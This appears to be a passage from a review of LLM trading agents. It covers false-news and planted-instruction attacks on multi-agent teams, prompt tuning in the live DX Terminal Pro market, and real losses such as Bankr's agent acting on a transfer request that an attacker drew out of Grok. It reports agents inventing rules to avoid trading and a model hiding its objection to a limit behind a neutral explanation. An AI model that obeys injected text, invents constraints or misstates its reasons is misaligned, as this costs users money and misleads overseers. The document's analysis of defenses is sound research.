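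Attacks that continued for the whole quarter did more damage. Without an attack, the voting team on GPT-4.1 beat buying and holding each asset by 12.3 percentage points. When the attacker kept pushing it to buy, false news cut this lead to 0.3 points, and planted instructions left the team 0.1 points behind. The central team started with a smaller lead, 5.4 points, and kept 1.4 under false news and 3.9 under planted instructions.

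Na and colleagues conclude that good performance without an attack does not guarantee financial robustness. But the voting team's advantage may have had little to do with skill. It chose to buy on only 11 of 305 days, so it must have held mostly cash, which does better than buying and holding when prices fall. An attack that makes such a team buy will bring its return close to that of the assets. In a rising market, the same attack could have raised the account's value, as the bullish campaigns against a single agent did.

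### One false story read by the whole team

Wang and Saxena tested three team designs on GPT-4o-mini with the same kinds of false information they had given to a single agent. In the first, a news analyst passed its work to a risk evaluator and then to a trader. In the second, three analysts reported to an aggregator, which wrote a summary for the trader. In the third, three analysts debated for two rounds before a trader read the full debate.

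They used eight stocks and repeated each test five times, which gave 200 attacked runs per design. An attack counted as successful if the action differed at all from the single agent's clean decision. Unlike in their main test, a change in the number of shares alone did not count.

| Text added to the news | One agent | In sequence | Central aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
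| A claimed change in market mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

A team that rarely trades could score well here without filtering anything, so Wang and Saxena also compared each design with its own clean decisions. The averages became 31% for the sequence, 9.5% for the aggregator and 83.5% for debate, and the ranking of the designs did not change.

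They credit the aggregator with checking the false claim against the other analysts' independent assessments. The table supports this for invented indicators, which real market data can contradict. For a concrete false fact, the aggregator did no better than the sequence, which had only one analyst. Most of the protection against false facts may have come from rewriting the story in cautious language before the trader saw it.

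The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run. In the two designs that avoided trading on it, the trader read a hedged summary and did not act. An operator who monitors only the messages between agents would therefore see the false story whether or not the team traded on it.

All three analysts in the debate had read the same false story, and Wang and Saxena argue that the discussion turned it into an apparent consensus. On a separate set of six stocks, they also added a false statement that the analysts had already agreed to sell. This raised the attack's success rate from 97% to 100% against the debate and from 83% to 100% against a single agent, so the statement was persuasive with or without a debate.

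### Voting and debating outside finance

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with voting in a controlled experiment. In the debate condition, one, two or all three members of a team received false passages, and the team answered questions about facts, common sense and morality. In the voting condition, three copies of the model with the same passages answered separately, and a majority vote decided the final answer.

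When one agent in three was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than a separate vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent persuaded others to change answers they would have kept in a vote. When most agents were misinformed, debate was often more accurate than the separate vote, by up to 24 points. Even after debate, though, a team whose members had all read the false passage was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

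These results only partly apply to trading. A model may already know enough to reject a false answer to a general knowledge question, and debate gives it another chance to do so. But if three trading agents all read the same report that an executive was arrested this morning, they cannot find out whether it is true by debating.

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). In a trading team, the agent that reads social media should therefore probably not speak last.

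Becker and colleagues also tested two defenses. One was a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. It raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all the agents had read the false passage and then voted, and it did not significantly hurt performance when the passage was true. But Kanaan and colleagues' warning made a model much worse at handling genuine requests, so an operator would have to test any warning on real news.

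The other defense, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, never raised accuracy. The other agents had already given their answers by then. The risk evaluator in Wang and Saxena's sequence may have helped because it ran before the trader had reached a conclusion.

### Why central aggregation looks best in one study and worst in another

The central design had the lowest success rate in Wang and Saxena's tests but the highest in four of six rows of Na and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1. The two studies used "central" for different arrangements and attacked them differently.

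| | Na and colleagues | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker altered | A tenth of one analyst's articles or posts, or one analyst's prompt | One item in the news |
| Who read it | One analyst | All three analysts |
| Who made the decision | An agent that read the analysts' reports | A trader that read an aggregator's summary |
| What counted as success | A switch to the attacker's target | Any change from the single agent's clean action |
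| Model | GPT-4.1 or Qwen3 | GPT-4o-mini |

False news is the closest match to what Wang and Saxena tested. On GPT-4.1, it moved the central team to the attacker's target in 5.6% of cases when the target was selling and 23.6% when it was buying, not far from Wang and Saxena's 9%. The much higher rates of 55.7% and 61.6% came from altering an analyst's prompt, which Wang and Saxena did not try. An analyst with an altered objective can argue for the same trade every day, and a decision agent that reads its report directly may accept the argument.

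The studies also compared the central design with different alternatives. Wang and Saxena did not test a vote, which was the strongest design against every attack meant to cause selling in the GPT-4.1 tests. Their weakest design was a debate in which every agent had read the false story. In the hybrid team, the analysts also read each other's work, but only one of them had seen false news. False news meant to cause buying succeeded least often against that team, at 14.2%.

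The APS formula is a poor guide to how well Wang and Saxena's designs resist attack. The aggregator and the sequence each add one stage before the trader, so both would score 0.5, but attacks succeeded 9% of the time against the aggregator and 28% against the sequence. Two rounds of debate would score 0.33 and should be the safest, yet attacks succeeded 74% of the time. The formula counts the stages but does not account for what each one does or how many agents have read the false story.

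Teams can also be more vulnerable than single agents when the user is the attacker. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to agents that browse the web, use a computer or write code. Most of the team designs were more vulnerable than a single agent, and no design was always the safest. A team can divide a harmful request into steps that each look harmless, a risk that doesn't arise with a false news story.

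### Poisoned social posts

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a false signal travels inside a team of agents. The team had analysts for social media, news and company finances, a coordinator that combined their reports, and a separate risk controller. It used GPT-4o-mini to trade Apple shares over a test period in November 2021. Fake posts, all strongly negative, made up 15% to 75% of what the social media analyst read.

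They recorded each agent's numerical forecast with and without the fake posts. For one stock over $T$ days, the average shift is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t^{\text{attack}} - f_t^{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where $f_t$ is the forecast on day $t$. A negative value means that the agent became more pessimistic. The social media analyst's forecast moved by −0.78 when 15% of the posts were fake and by −1.41 when 75% were. The coordinator's moved by −0.41 and −0.59, so the other two analysts absorbed part of the signal but not all of it.

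The next table compares six designs. Each range covers the five levels of poisoning, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Design | Shift in the final forecast | Change in the month's return |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 points |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 |
| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 |
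| Three coordinators, each with two of the three sources | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 |
| *TradingAgents* | −0.15 to −0.25 | −1.7 to −2.1 |

The single agent did worst on both measures. When Sua and colleagues repeated the tests of their own designs on Qwen2.5, a small model, the single agent's forecast again shifted the most, but the team with one coordinator lost more money at the two heaviest levels of poisoning. The ranking among the teams is even less certain. In a separate test, fake posts that were randomly positive or negative raised the return of the team with one coordinator by 0.9 to 2.3 points. If posts with no consistent message can change the result that much, most differences between team designs are too small to interpret.

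The month also affects the results. Apple's shares rose in November 2021, so false bad news that kept an agent out of the market was bound to cost money. GPT-4o-mini's training data include that month, and the model may have memorized the rise. Sharpe ratios are especially unreliable over such a short period. For *TradingAgents*, the lightest poisoning lowered the return by 2.1 points but raised the annualized Sharpe ratio by 7.8, because the account became less volatile.

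The design with three coordinators is the most useful for an operator. One coordinator read about company finances and social media, another about social media and news, and the third about news and company finances. The third never received the social media analyst's report, and one coordinator's forecast moved by only −0.02 to −0.04.

Sua and colleagues say that the final agent discounted the extreme views. On GPT-4o-mini, however, simply averaging the three coordinators' shifts would have given −0.31 to −0.47, close to the actual result, so most of the benefit seems to have come from including a coordinator that had not read the poisoned source. On Qwen2.5, the final shift was clearly smaller than the average, so discounting may have helped.

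Keeping one agent away from social media would not help if the same false story also appeared in the news. Agents have to be separated by the original source of their information, because two agents that read different websites are not independent if both sites copied the same post.

### Can a cautious team still act on real news?

A team that turns every surprising report into a hedged summary will resist false stories, but it may ignore true ones too. Wang and Saxena list the central aggregator's false-positive rate as about 0%, measured against its own clean decisions. Those decisions came from ordinary news, and the clean team traded only one of the eight stocks. The test therefore can't show how the aggregator would respond to a true report of an arrest or a takeover.

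As with a single agent, a better test would compare how often the team acts on matched pairs of true and false stories. If it acts on 9% of both, it is ignoring most news whether or not the news is true.

Teams are also slow and use many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Becker and colleagues' three-agent debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while three separate answers and a vote used 900 to 4,800. *TradingAgents* takes more than 240 seconds per decision, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. That delay hardly matters to an agent like Wang's, which makes decisions every fifth day after the market closes, but the price could move before an agent that trades on breaking news has acted.

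## Prompt wording, hard limits and logs in a live market of 3,505 agents

The agents in DX Terminal Pro worked alone, made a decision about every five minutes and traded their owners' real money. Barton and colleagues built the system at DX Research Group (DXRG), which develops experimental trading systems, and ran it for 21 days from 26 February 2026. The biased text in this case came from the operator's own prompt, not from an attacker.

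### From a user's settings to a completed trade

Each of 3,505 users deposited ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, in a vault, a blockchain program that holds the money and carries out the agent's trades. The agents could buy and sell 12 memecoins created for the event, and every trade cost 2.3%. According to a DXRG announcement published by AAP, at set intervals from day 7 to day 19 the organizers eliminated the coin with the lowest market value. Its holders received compensation.

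Users could not place ordinary trades themselves, but they could change the agent's settings, add money, withdraw unspent ether, pause the agent or close the vault. In a press release, DXRG (2026) warned them that they could lose everything they deposited.

Every agent ran on the same model, the July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, with the same prompt template. The agents therefore differed only in their users' settings and in what their vaults had done so far. A trade took five steps:

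1. The user set five sliders from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding period and diversification. The user could also write strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date. The blockchain stored all of this.
2. Before each decision, software read the latest settings and combined them with market data, the vault's holdings and the agent's recent decisions to make a prompt.
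3. The model chose exactly one action (buy, sell or observe) and gave a short reason. Observing meant making no trade.
4. Software rejected replies it could not parse and orders that broke a limit.
5. A restricted account sent the remaining orders to the vault, and the blockchain recorded the trades.

The agents made 7.5 million decisions, which led to about 300,000 actions on the blockchain. About 96% of the time, then, they did nothing.

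### Failures found before launch

Barton and colleagues wrote 24 versions of the prompt in about three weeks and tested them on groups of about 2,000 agents. Between those tests, they replayed 3,000 saved situations, changing only the prompt and keeping the market, holdings, strategy and settings the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the reasons agents gave in 4,900 samples of their reasoning.

| Failure | Change to the prompt | Result |
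|---|---|---|
| Agents sold because of rules that did not exist | Removed law-like wording, described past decisions as context and banned invented rules | 57% to 3% of sell decisions |
| Agents avoided trading because of fees | Put the fee next to the coins' typical price moves | 32.5% to under 10% of decisions to observe |
| Suggested numbers became targets | Replaced percentages with comparisons | Trading rose with the activity slider again |
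| Agents sold a crashing coin although its holders were due compensation | Explained the payout before the crash | Share of ether invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Agents treated the time since their last trade as a signal | Banned fixed schedules and removed repetitive entries from memory | Fewer cases, no figure given |

These figures come from the internal records of the product's developers and are reported without margins of error. The trades and settings in the live event are public on the blockchain, so outsiders can check them more easily than the prompt test results.

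### A sentence about fees

In version 2.8 of the prompt, the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in paragraph 8, and 3% of the reasoning samples mentioned fees. In version 2.9, the same sentence was in paragraph 1, and 74% mentioned them. Version 2.9 also introduced suggested limits on how often agents should trade, although Barton and colleagues say that the model, wording and market were the same in both versions. The limits probably don't explain why fees came up so much more often, but they could have affected how much the agents traded.

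A mention of fees is not a mistake, and Barton and colleagues wanted the agents to take fees into account. The problem was that fees became the main reason for about a third of the decisions to observe. An agent pays the fee when it buys and again when it sells, so to break even it needs a price rise $r$ such that

$$(1-0.023)^2(1+r) = 1,$$

which gives a rise of 4.8%. The coins typically moved 10% to 50% in a day. Placing the fee next to that range gave the agents a way to judge whether a trade could cover its cost.

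The order of text in the prompt could also override a user's instructions. When high-priority strategies came after general advice to trade less, the advice still blocked trades in 68.6% of decisions to observe. Barton and colleagues fixed this by putting the exception for high-priority strategies before the advice.

Other models have had similar problems with order. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a live test in autumn 2025 that gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them the other way round, even though the prompt stated the order, so a rise from 101 to 103 would look like a fall from 103 to 101. Listing the oldest price first solved the problem.

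Order seems to matter most when the choice is close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models on pairs of investments, each shown in both orders. Position never decided the choice when one investment was better on both risk and return. It decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% of choices between investments that the model should have valued equally. The preference for options near the top also grows as lists get longer, according to *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026). An agent choosing among a dozen memecoins with no earnings faces many close choices, but Barton and colleagues do not report whether a coin's place in the list affected how often agents bought it.

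*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) did find such an effect in DXAP, a successor system that traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. DXAP's prompt listed the three assets with the largest gains. Agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth, although the two had similar market data. An operator who shortens a list to save space can therefore change what thousands of customers buy.

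### Numbers and payouts

Version 2.9 of the DX Terminal Pro prompt suggested that agents spend a minimum share of turns only observing, with a different minimum for each activity setting. The model treated these minimums as targets. By version 2.12, agents at the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of turns, less often than agents at the next setting down (12.9%) or the middle setting (10.7%).

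Some agents also treated a maximum as a target. After reading that they could allocate up to 33%, they aimed for equal holdings and kept trading to restore them, paying the fee each time. Removing numbers worked for general guidance about pace, but if an operator needs an exact maximum, enforcing it in software is safer than relying on the model to interpret "up to" correctly.

The payout problem was different because the agents were missing the point of a rule specific to this market. An agent that owns a coin close to elimination can sell it now or wait for the compensation. Waiting is better when

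$$C > (1-0.023)\,P,$$

where $C$ is the value of the compensation and $P$ is what the holding is worth at the current price. A price chart shows only $P$. In testing, a coin called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

Barton and colleagues then rewrote the passage so that it explained the payout first and the crash second. In the affected test group, the share of ether invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%, the largest change from any single revision. But the rewrite also explained the rules more fully, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the new order. The share invested also doesn't show whether agents stopped selling into crashes or whether holding would have earned them more.

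### Invented rules came back in live trading

Agents often justified a sale with a numbered rule that was not in the prompt. Each prompt included the agent's recent decisions, so an invented rule could look like a precedent and lead to further sales. This resembles the false memories in the ElizaOS tests, except that the agent wrote the false entry itself.

The fall from 57% to 3% may overstate the improvement. Barton and colleagues measured the problem by looking for invented rules in the agents' reasoning, and one of their fixes was to ban such rules in the prompt. An agent could have stopped naming a rule but kept selling for the same reason. Comparing sales in the same replayed situations would show whether the agents' behavior also changed.

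Invented rules were also more common in the live event than the 3% found in testing, although the live and test figures count different decisions and are not directly comparable. In their September paper, Barton and colleagues report that invented rules affected 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The prompt template did not change during the event, so better wording cannot explain this fall. Between 41% and 54% of decisions to observe involved invented rules throughout the event.

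### Was it a mistake to hold back?

Barton and colleagues treated too little trading as a failure. They judged each prompt by measures such as the trading rate and the share of ether invested, and two of their main fixes made agents more likely to trade or stay invested. The live results cast some doubt on whether this helped users. The median vault ended with 0.492 times its starting value and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit, so an agent that never traded would have kept all its ether and done better than most.

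Fees alone could cause a loss of this size. Fifteen purchases and sales of the whole balance, at unchanged prices, would leave

$$(1-0.023)^{30} \approx 0.50$$

of the starting amount. Barton and colleagues don't report how much of the typical loss came from fees and how much from falling prices. Users still withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited. This is compatible with a median loss of about half, because one vault's loss can be another's gain and because large vaults count for more in the total.

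The users had joined a trading contest, so an agent that refused to trade would have disappointed many of them. No vaults ran on an earlier prompt, so nobody can tell whether the fixes increased or reduced losses. But tuning a prompt until agents trade as often as expected does not show that they should trade that often.

### Sliders and written strategies

All five sliders worked in the intended direction. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8% of turns, or about 8 to 10 times a day at 12 to 15 turns an hour. Those at the highest setting traded on 16.8% of turns, or about 48 to 60 times a day. Agents spent an average of about 2% of their available ether per purchase at the lowest trade size setting and about 95% at the highest. The sliders for holding period and diversification had weaker effects, because other rules in the prompt also influenced when agents sold.

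Users who wrote concrete strategies did better. Those who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The September paper gives the same figure but compares these users with the median, so the comparison group is uncertain. Users who know when they want to sell may also be more experienced traders, and Barton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign instructions at random.

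Among 87 owners who set up their agents without using the chat, 41% made a profit (95% interval about 31% to 52%), compared with 16.2% for all vaults. But this was the highest rate among several groups, which makes it more likely to be partly due to chance. These owners could also write strategies in the settings menu, so this is not a comparison of sliders with free text.

The two DXRG systems behaved differently when a slider and a written strategy conflicted. In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 3.95% of turns if their strategy contained insistent instructions to trade, compared with 1.51% otherwise. The text therefore more than doubled the trading rate, although Barton and colleagues describe the slider as a constraint on the text. In DXAP, written strategies often overrode the frequency slider completely. Users who set a slider to 1 probably expect a firm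 limit, but neither system provided one.

### What the hard limits stopped

The sliders and strategies reached the model only as text, so it could misread them. Other controls worked outside the model.

| Layer | Examples | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that shape the prompt | Sliders, written strategies, recent decisions | Influence what the model chooses |
| Hard limits | Maximum trade size, slippage limit, permitted coins, balance checks, no power to withdraw | Stop an order that breaks them |
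| Logs | Prompts, reasoning, orders, trading rates | Help the operator find faults later |

The trade-size slider and the maximum trade size are easy to confuse. Suppose a user sets the slider to 1, which usually leads to purchases of about 2% of the available ether, and leaves the maximum at 100%. If the model misreads a strategy and spends 95%, the order is still valid, whereas a maximum of 5% would have blocked it.

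Slippage is the difference between the price an agent expects and the price it gets. With a slippage limit $s$, the trade goes through only if

$$\text{coins received} \ge (1-s) \times \text{coins expected}.$$

Hard limits protect users only if they are strict enough. Users could set $s$ anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. At 50%, an agent that expected 1,000 coins could receive 500 and the trade would still count as valid.

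The maximum trade size also applied to each trade separately. With a limit of 20% of the available ether, an agent could spend 89% of its ether in ten consecutive purchases within an hour. The prompt included guidance to wait about 20 minutes before buying the same coin again, but this was not a hard limit and did not apply to buying different coins.

The strictest limit was on the account that submitted the trades, which could swap coins but could not withdraw money, change the settings or use other programs on the blockchain. The false memories that redirected payments in the ElizaOS tests would therefore have had no effect on where the money went.

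None of these limits would have stopped the failures found before launch, because a sale based on an invented rule is still a valid order.

### The 99.9% settlement rate

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid submitted transactions settled, meaning that the blockchain completed them. This figure leaves out replies that the software could not parse and orders that it rejected. The share of attempted trades that succeed is

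$$P(\text{settles}) = P(\text{passes the checks}) \times P(\text{settles} \mid \text{passes}),$$

and 99.9% is only the second factor. If the checks rejected 10% of attempted trades, about 90% would settle. Barton and colleagues counted the rejections separately but do not publish the rate. Their September paper also describes the 99.9% as an internal figure from a single source.

In another of the paper's tests, models had to construct a swap on the Ethereum network. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time in March 2026. Adding software like DX Terminal Pro's raised the success rate to 99.9%, matching the earlier figure. The test shows that software can correct many badly formed orders, but neither 99.9% figure measures whether a trade followed the user's wishes.

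Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the Trading Loop* that shorter report formats were easier for software to parse but could change the agents' recommendations. An operator who changes the reply format to reduce parsing errors should therefore check the resulting trades as well as the error rate.

### Finding the cause of an error

For each decision, DX Terminal Pro's log linked the user's settings to the prompt, the model's reasoning, its chosen action, the result of the checks and the final transaction. Suppose a user writes a high-priority strategy to buy a coin after a 10% fall. The price falls 12%, and the vault buys nothing. The log could reveal any of these causes:

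| Part of the log | What a reviewer might find | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The strategy expired the day before | The user's instructions |
| Prompt | Advice to wait comes before the strategy | The operator's template |
| Market data | The listed price has fallen only 8% | Late data |
| Reasoning and action | The model observed because of an invented rule | The model's reading of the prompt |
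| Checks | The order exceeded the maximum trade size | A limit that worked as intended |
| Transaction | The price moved past the slippage limit | A fast market |

A record of trades alone would show the same missing purchase in all six cases. Outsiders who study ElizaOS agents usually have only this kind of record. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) explains that a public wallet shows the transactions but not how the owner configured the agent. DX Terminal Pro's settings were public, so an outsider could at least check whether the strategy had expired.

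Agents can also appear cautious for purely technical reasons. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes agents that built prediction models and could stake money on them. With the same prompts, all 16 agents on Claude Opus 5.5 staked money, but 8 of 16 on GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In one experiment, the agents that staked nothing had ended their turn while still building their models, and the software never restarted them, so a prompt encouraging bolder trading would not have fixed the problem.

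The log also lets the operator test a suspected cause. If the fee sentence seems to be the problem, the operator can move it, rerun the saved decision several times and compare the actions with repeated runs of the original prompt. This is stronger evidence than the reason the model gave at the time.

### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

A model's stated reason can leave out what influenced its decision. In MEMEbench, models cited market data for choices that a coin's name had influenced. Nof1 found a more deliberate mismatch when it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of three holds in a row. The model objected to the limit in its internal reasoning, then issued a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and went back to holding.

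A model can also state a relevant fact and then ignore it. In DXAP, agents traded with borrowed money, and the exchange automatically closed, or liquidated, positions whose losses became too large. The prompt told agents to calculate how far the price was from the level that would trigger liquidation before opening a position. They stated this distance in 45% of cases, but their positions were the same size whether or not they stated it. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

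An agent's stated reasoning can still help a reviewer find errors. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Comparing the stated reason with the current settings exposed the error.

The percentages from the DX Terminal Pro tests have a further weakness, because a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the reasoning. If it mistook a real rule for an invented one, the count would be wrong even if the trading agent had reported its reasons accurately. Barton and colleagues compared the labels with measures such as the trading rate, which can show a broad change in behavior but not an error in an individual label.

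### When thousands of agents buy the same coin

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a coin called FEET within one hour, without any agent needing to break a limit. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute.

The agents could not message each other, but they all saw the same market data. Each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that the next agents saw, which gave them another reason to buy. Barton and colleagues think the shared model and prompt probably made the rush larger, but they did not isolate a cause. Copies of one model can make similar forecasts. In the forecasting tests in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten agents on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.2 for ten agents on different models.

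Some of the 1,544 purchases may also have followed instructions from users who had noticed the same coin. Users could not place trades themselves, but the final prompt told agents to carry out high-priority instructions such as "buy now" immediately. Counting the vaults that had such instructions at the time would help separate the users' herding from the agents'.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten vaults sold the same coin within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a market this busy. The event's 300,000 actions average about 100 every ten minutes. If half were sales, each of the 12 coins would average about four sales in that time, so a popular coin could often reach ten without any chain reaction. The largest cascade is more striking, with 438 sales of a coin called POOPCOIN and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

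About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the coin being traded. Barton and colleagues conclude that agents running the same model can behave differently when their settings and holdings differ. However, the figure doesn't show that the orders were balanced, because a period with 99 purchases and one sale would also count as two-sided trading.

Portfolios also became more alike during the event. The average overlap between two vaults, measured as the number of coins both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Some increase was likely anyway, because the organizers kept eliminating coins, which left fewer to choose from. There is no comparison with human traders in the same market, and Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

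Hard limits on individual vaults do little about this kind of rush. For newly launched coins, DX Terminal Pro capped each purchase at 0.01 ETH, raised the cap every five minutes and removed it after 50 minutes. But 1,544 vaults that each bought 0.01 ETH of a coin would still spend more than 15 ETH in total. Limiting that total would require market-wide controls, such as the trading halts that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested in simulation.

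## Losses and safeguards in agents that handle customers' money

The account that submitted trades for DX Terminal Pro's agents could not send money elsewhere. The agents in three widely reported losses could, and each lost money through a transfer rather than a bad trade. None of the money belonged to a retail customer. But retail brokers now let customers connect agents to their accounts, and these three cases help show which of the brokers' safeguards matter.

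### An intruder in AIXBT's dashboard

AIXBT is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X. On 18 March 2025, it sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer said that a hacker had gained access to its dashboard. The hacker then queued two malicious replies that led to the transfer. The maintainer denied that anyone had manipulated the agent itself.

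The agent's own posts contradicted this. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, it wrote that it "got baited" into sending the money, and at one point gave the loss as 30 ether. The maintainer's version is more credible, because a model's explanations of its own actions are often unreliable and this agent got the amount wrong. But the maintainer had a reason to play down any weakness in the agent, since the price of AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% that day.

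Nobody had published a detailed technical account when The Block reported the loss, so it is unclear what the queued replies were. If the model read them before it decided to pay, the intruder manipulated its context. If they were finished messages that other software carried out, the model may not have decided anything. Either way, the attack began with stolen access, so a filter on public posts would not have stopped it. The reports mention no transfer cap or second approval that an intruder in the dashboard would have faced.

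### The tip that emptied a wallet

In February 2026, Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency, access to trading software and an account on X. Strangers created a memecoin named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sent it to people who begged for money.

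On 22 February, the agent sent one of them every token it had. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, so Pash started a new one. The agent's notes on disk survived, but it had never written down that it already owned the 52 million tokens. Software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before a long conversation is compressed, but it did not do so before the crash.

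Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It learned its habit of giving tokens away but not what was in its wallet. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat a sick uncle, the agent bought around $300 of the coin, looked at its balance and took the whole balance for the purchase. It should have calculated

$$\text{tokens bought} = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}},$$

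where $B$ is the balance. It used $B_{\text{after}}$ alone. At the prices implied by the reported values, $300 would have bought about 35,000 to 62,000 tokens.

Pash ruled out prompt injection. The stranger's story prompted the gift but does not explain its size. Here the stored history was missing true information, unlike in the ElizaOS tests, where it contained false information. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the transfer to a misread request, which Pash's account does not support.

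Reports value the transfer at between $250,000 and $450,000, but they describe the same event, in which the agent sent 52 or 53 million tokens to one recipient. According to 36Crypto, the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and more than $420,000 after publicity raised the price. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, so the later price rise does not explain every difference between the reports.

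| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $300 | The intended gift, according to Pash |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got by selling the tokens within 15 minutes |
| About $250,000 | Market value at the time of the transfer, according to 36Crypto |
| $441,000 to $450,000 | SolanaFloor's and Pash's valuations |
| Almost $550,000 | Market value later, according to SolanaFloor |

The market values are the number of tokens multiplied by the current price. Nobody could have sold 5% of a small coin's supply at that price, which is probably why the recipient got only $40,000. The wallet ended the weekend with more than $300,000, because the publicity increased trading in the coin and the agent earned a fee on every trade.

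The agent needed a hard limit on the value of each transfer. A cap of $500 would have allowed its usual gifts and blocked this one.

### A transfer order written by another company's chatbot

Manipulated text caused a loss in May 2026. Bankr runs an agent that transfers and trades cryptocurrency when users ask it to in posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker used a public post to get Grok to publish a transfer request. Bankr's agent treated the request as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Estimates of their value range from $150,000 to $200,000.

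An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored posts from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left the block out when they rewrote the agent. Repeating the old security tests on the new version would probably have shown that the block was missing.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* lists three other controls that would have changed the outcome: a list of approved recipients, a spending limit and confirmation by a person. Bankr's documentation already described some optional controls of this kind, but they could do little to protect Grok's wallet because nobody at xAI administered it.

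The attacker returned about 80% of the money. A group representing holders of the coin said the offer to return it came only after the community had identified the attacker. A victim of an anonymous thief could not count on the same result.

### What retail brokers allow

Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public let customers use agents to trade. The table uses the companies' own pages for Robinhood and Interactive Brokers, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) for Public.

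| | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent trades | A separate account | A separate "AI Partition" | Inside the customer's brokerage environment |
| Spending cap | The money in that account | The cash in the partition | None listed |
| Approval | On by default, with exceptions | Every order, unless the customer qualifies for autonomous trading | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
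| Alerts | For each trade | For each trade | None listed |
| How to stop the agent | Disconnect it | Revoke its access | None listed |
| Who bears a loss | The customer | The customer | The customer |

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can place trades only in its own account but can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore limits how much a misled agent can spend, but the agent could still reveal information from the customer's other accounts.

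Robinhood's trading pages list no further spending limit. When Robinhood (2026) launched the service in May, it also announced a customer-set spending limit, but that limit applies to a credit card for agents. If the trading agent is free to act, a single false headline could therefore lead it to trade everything in the account.

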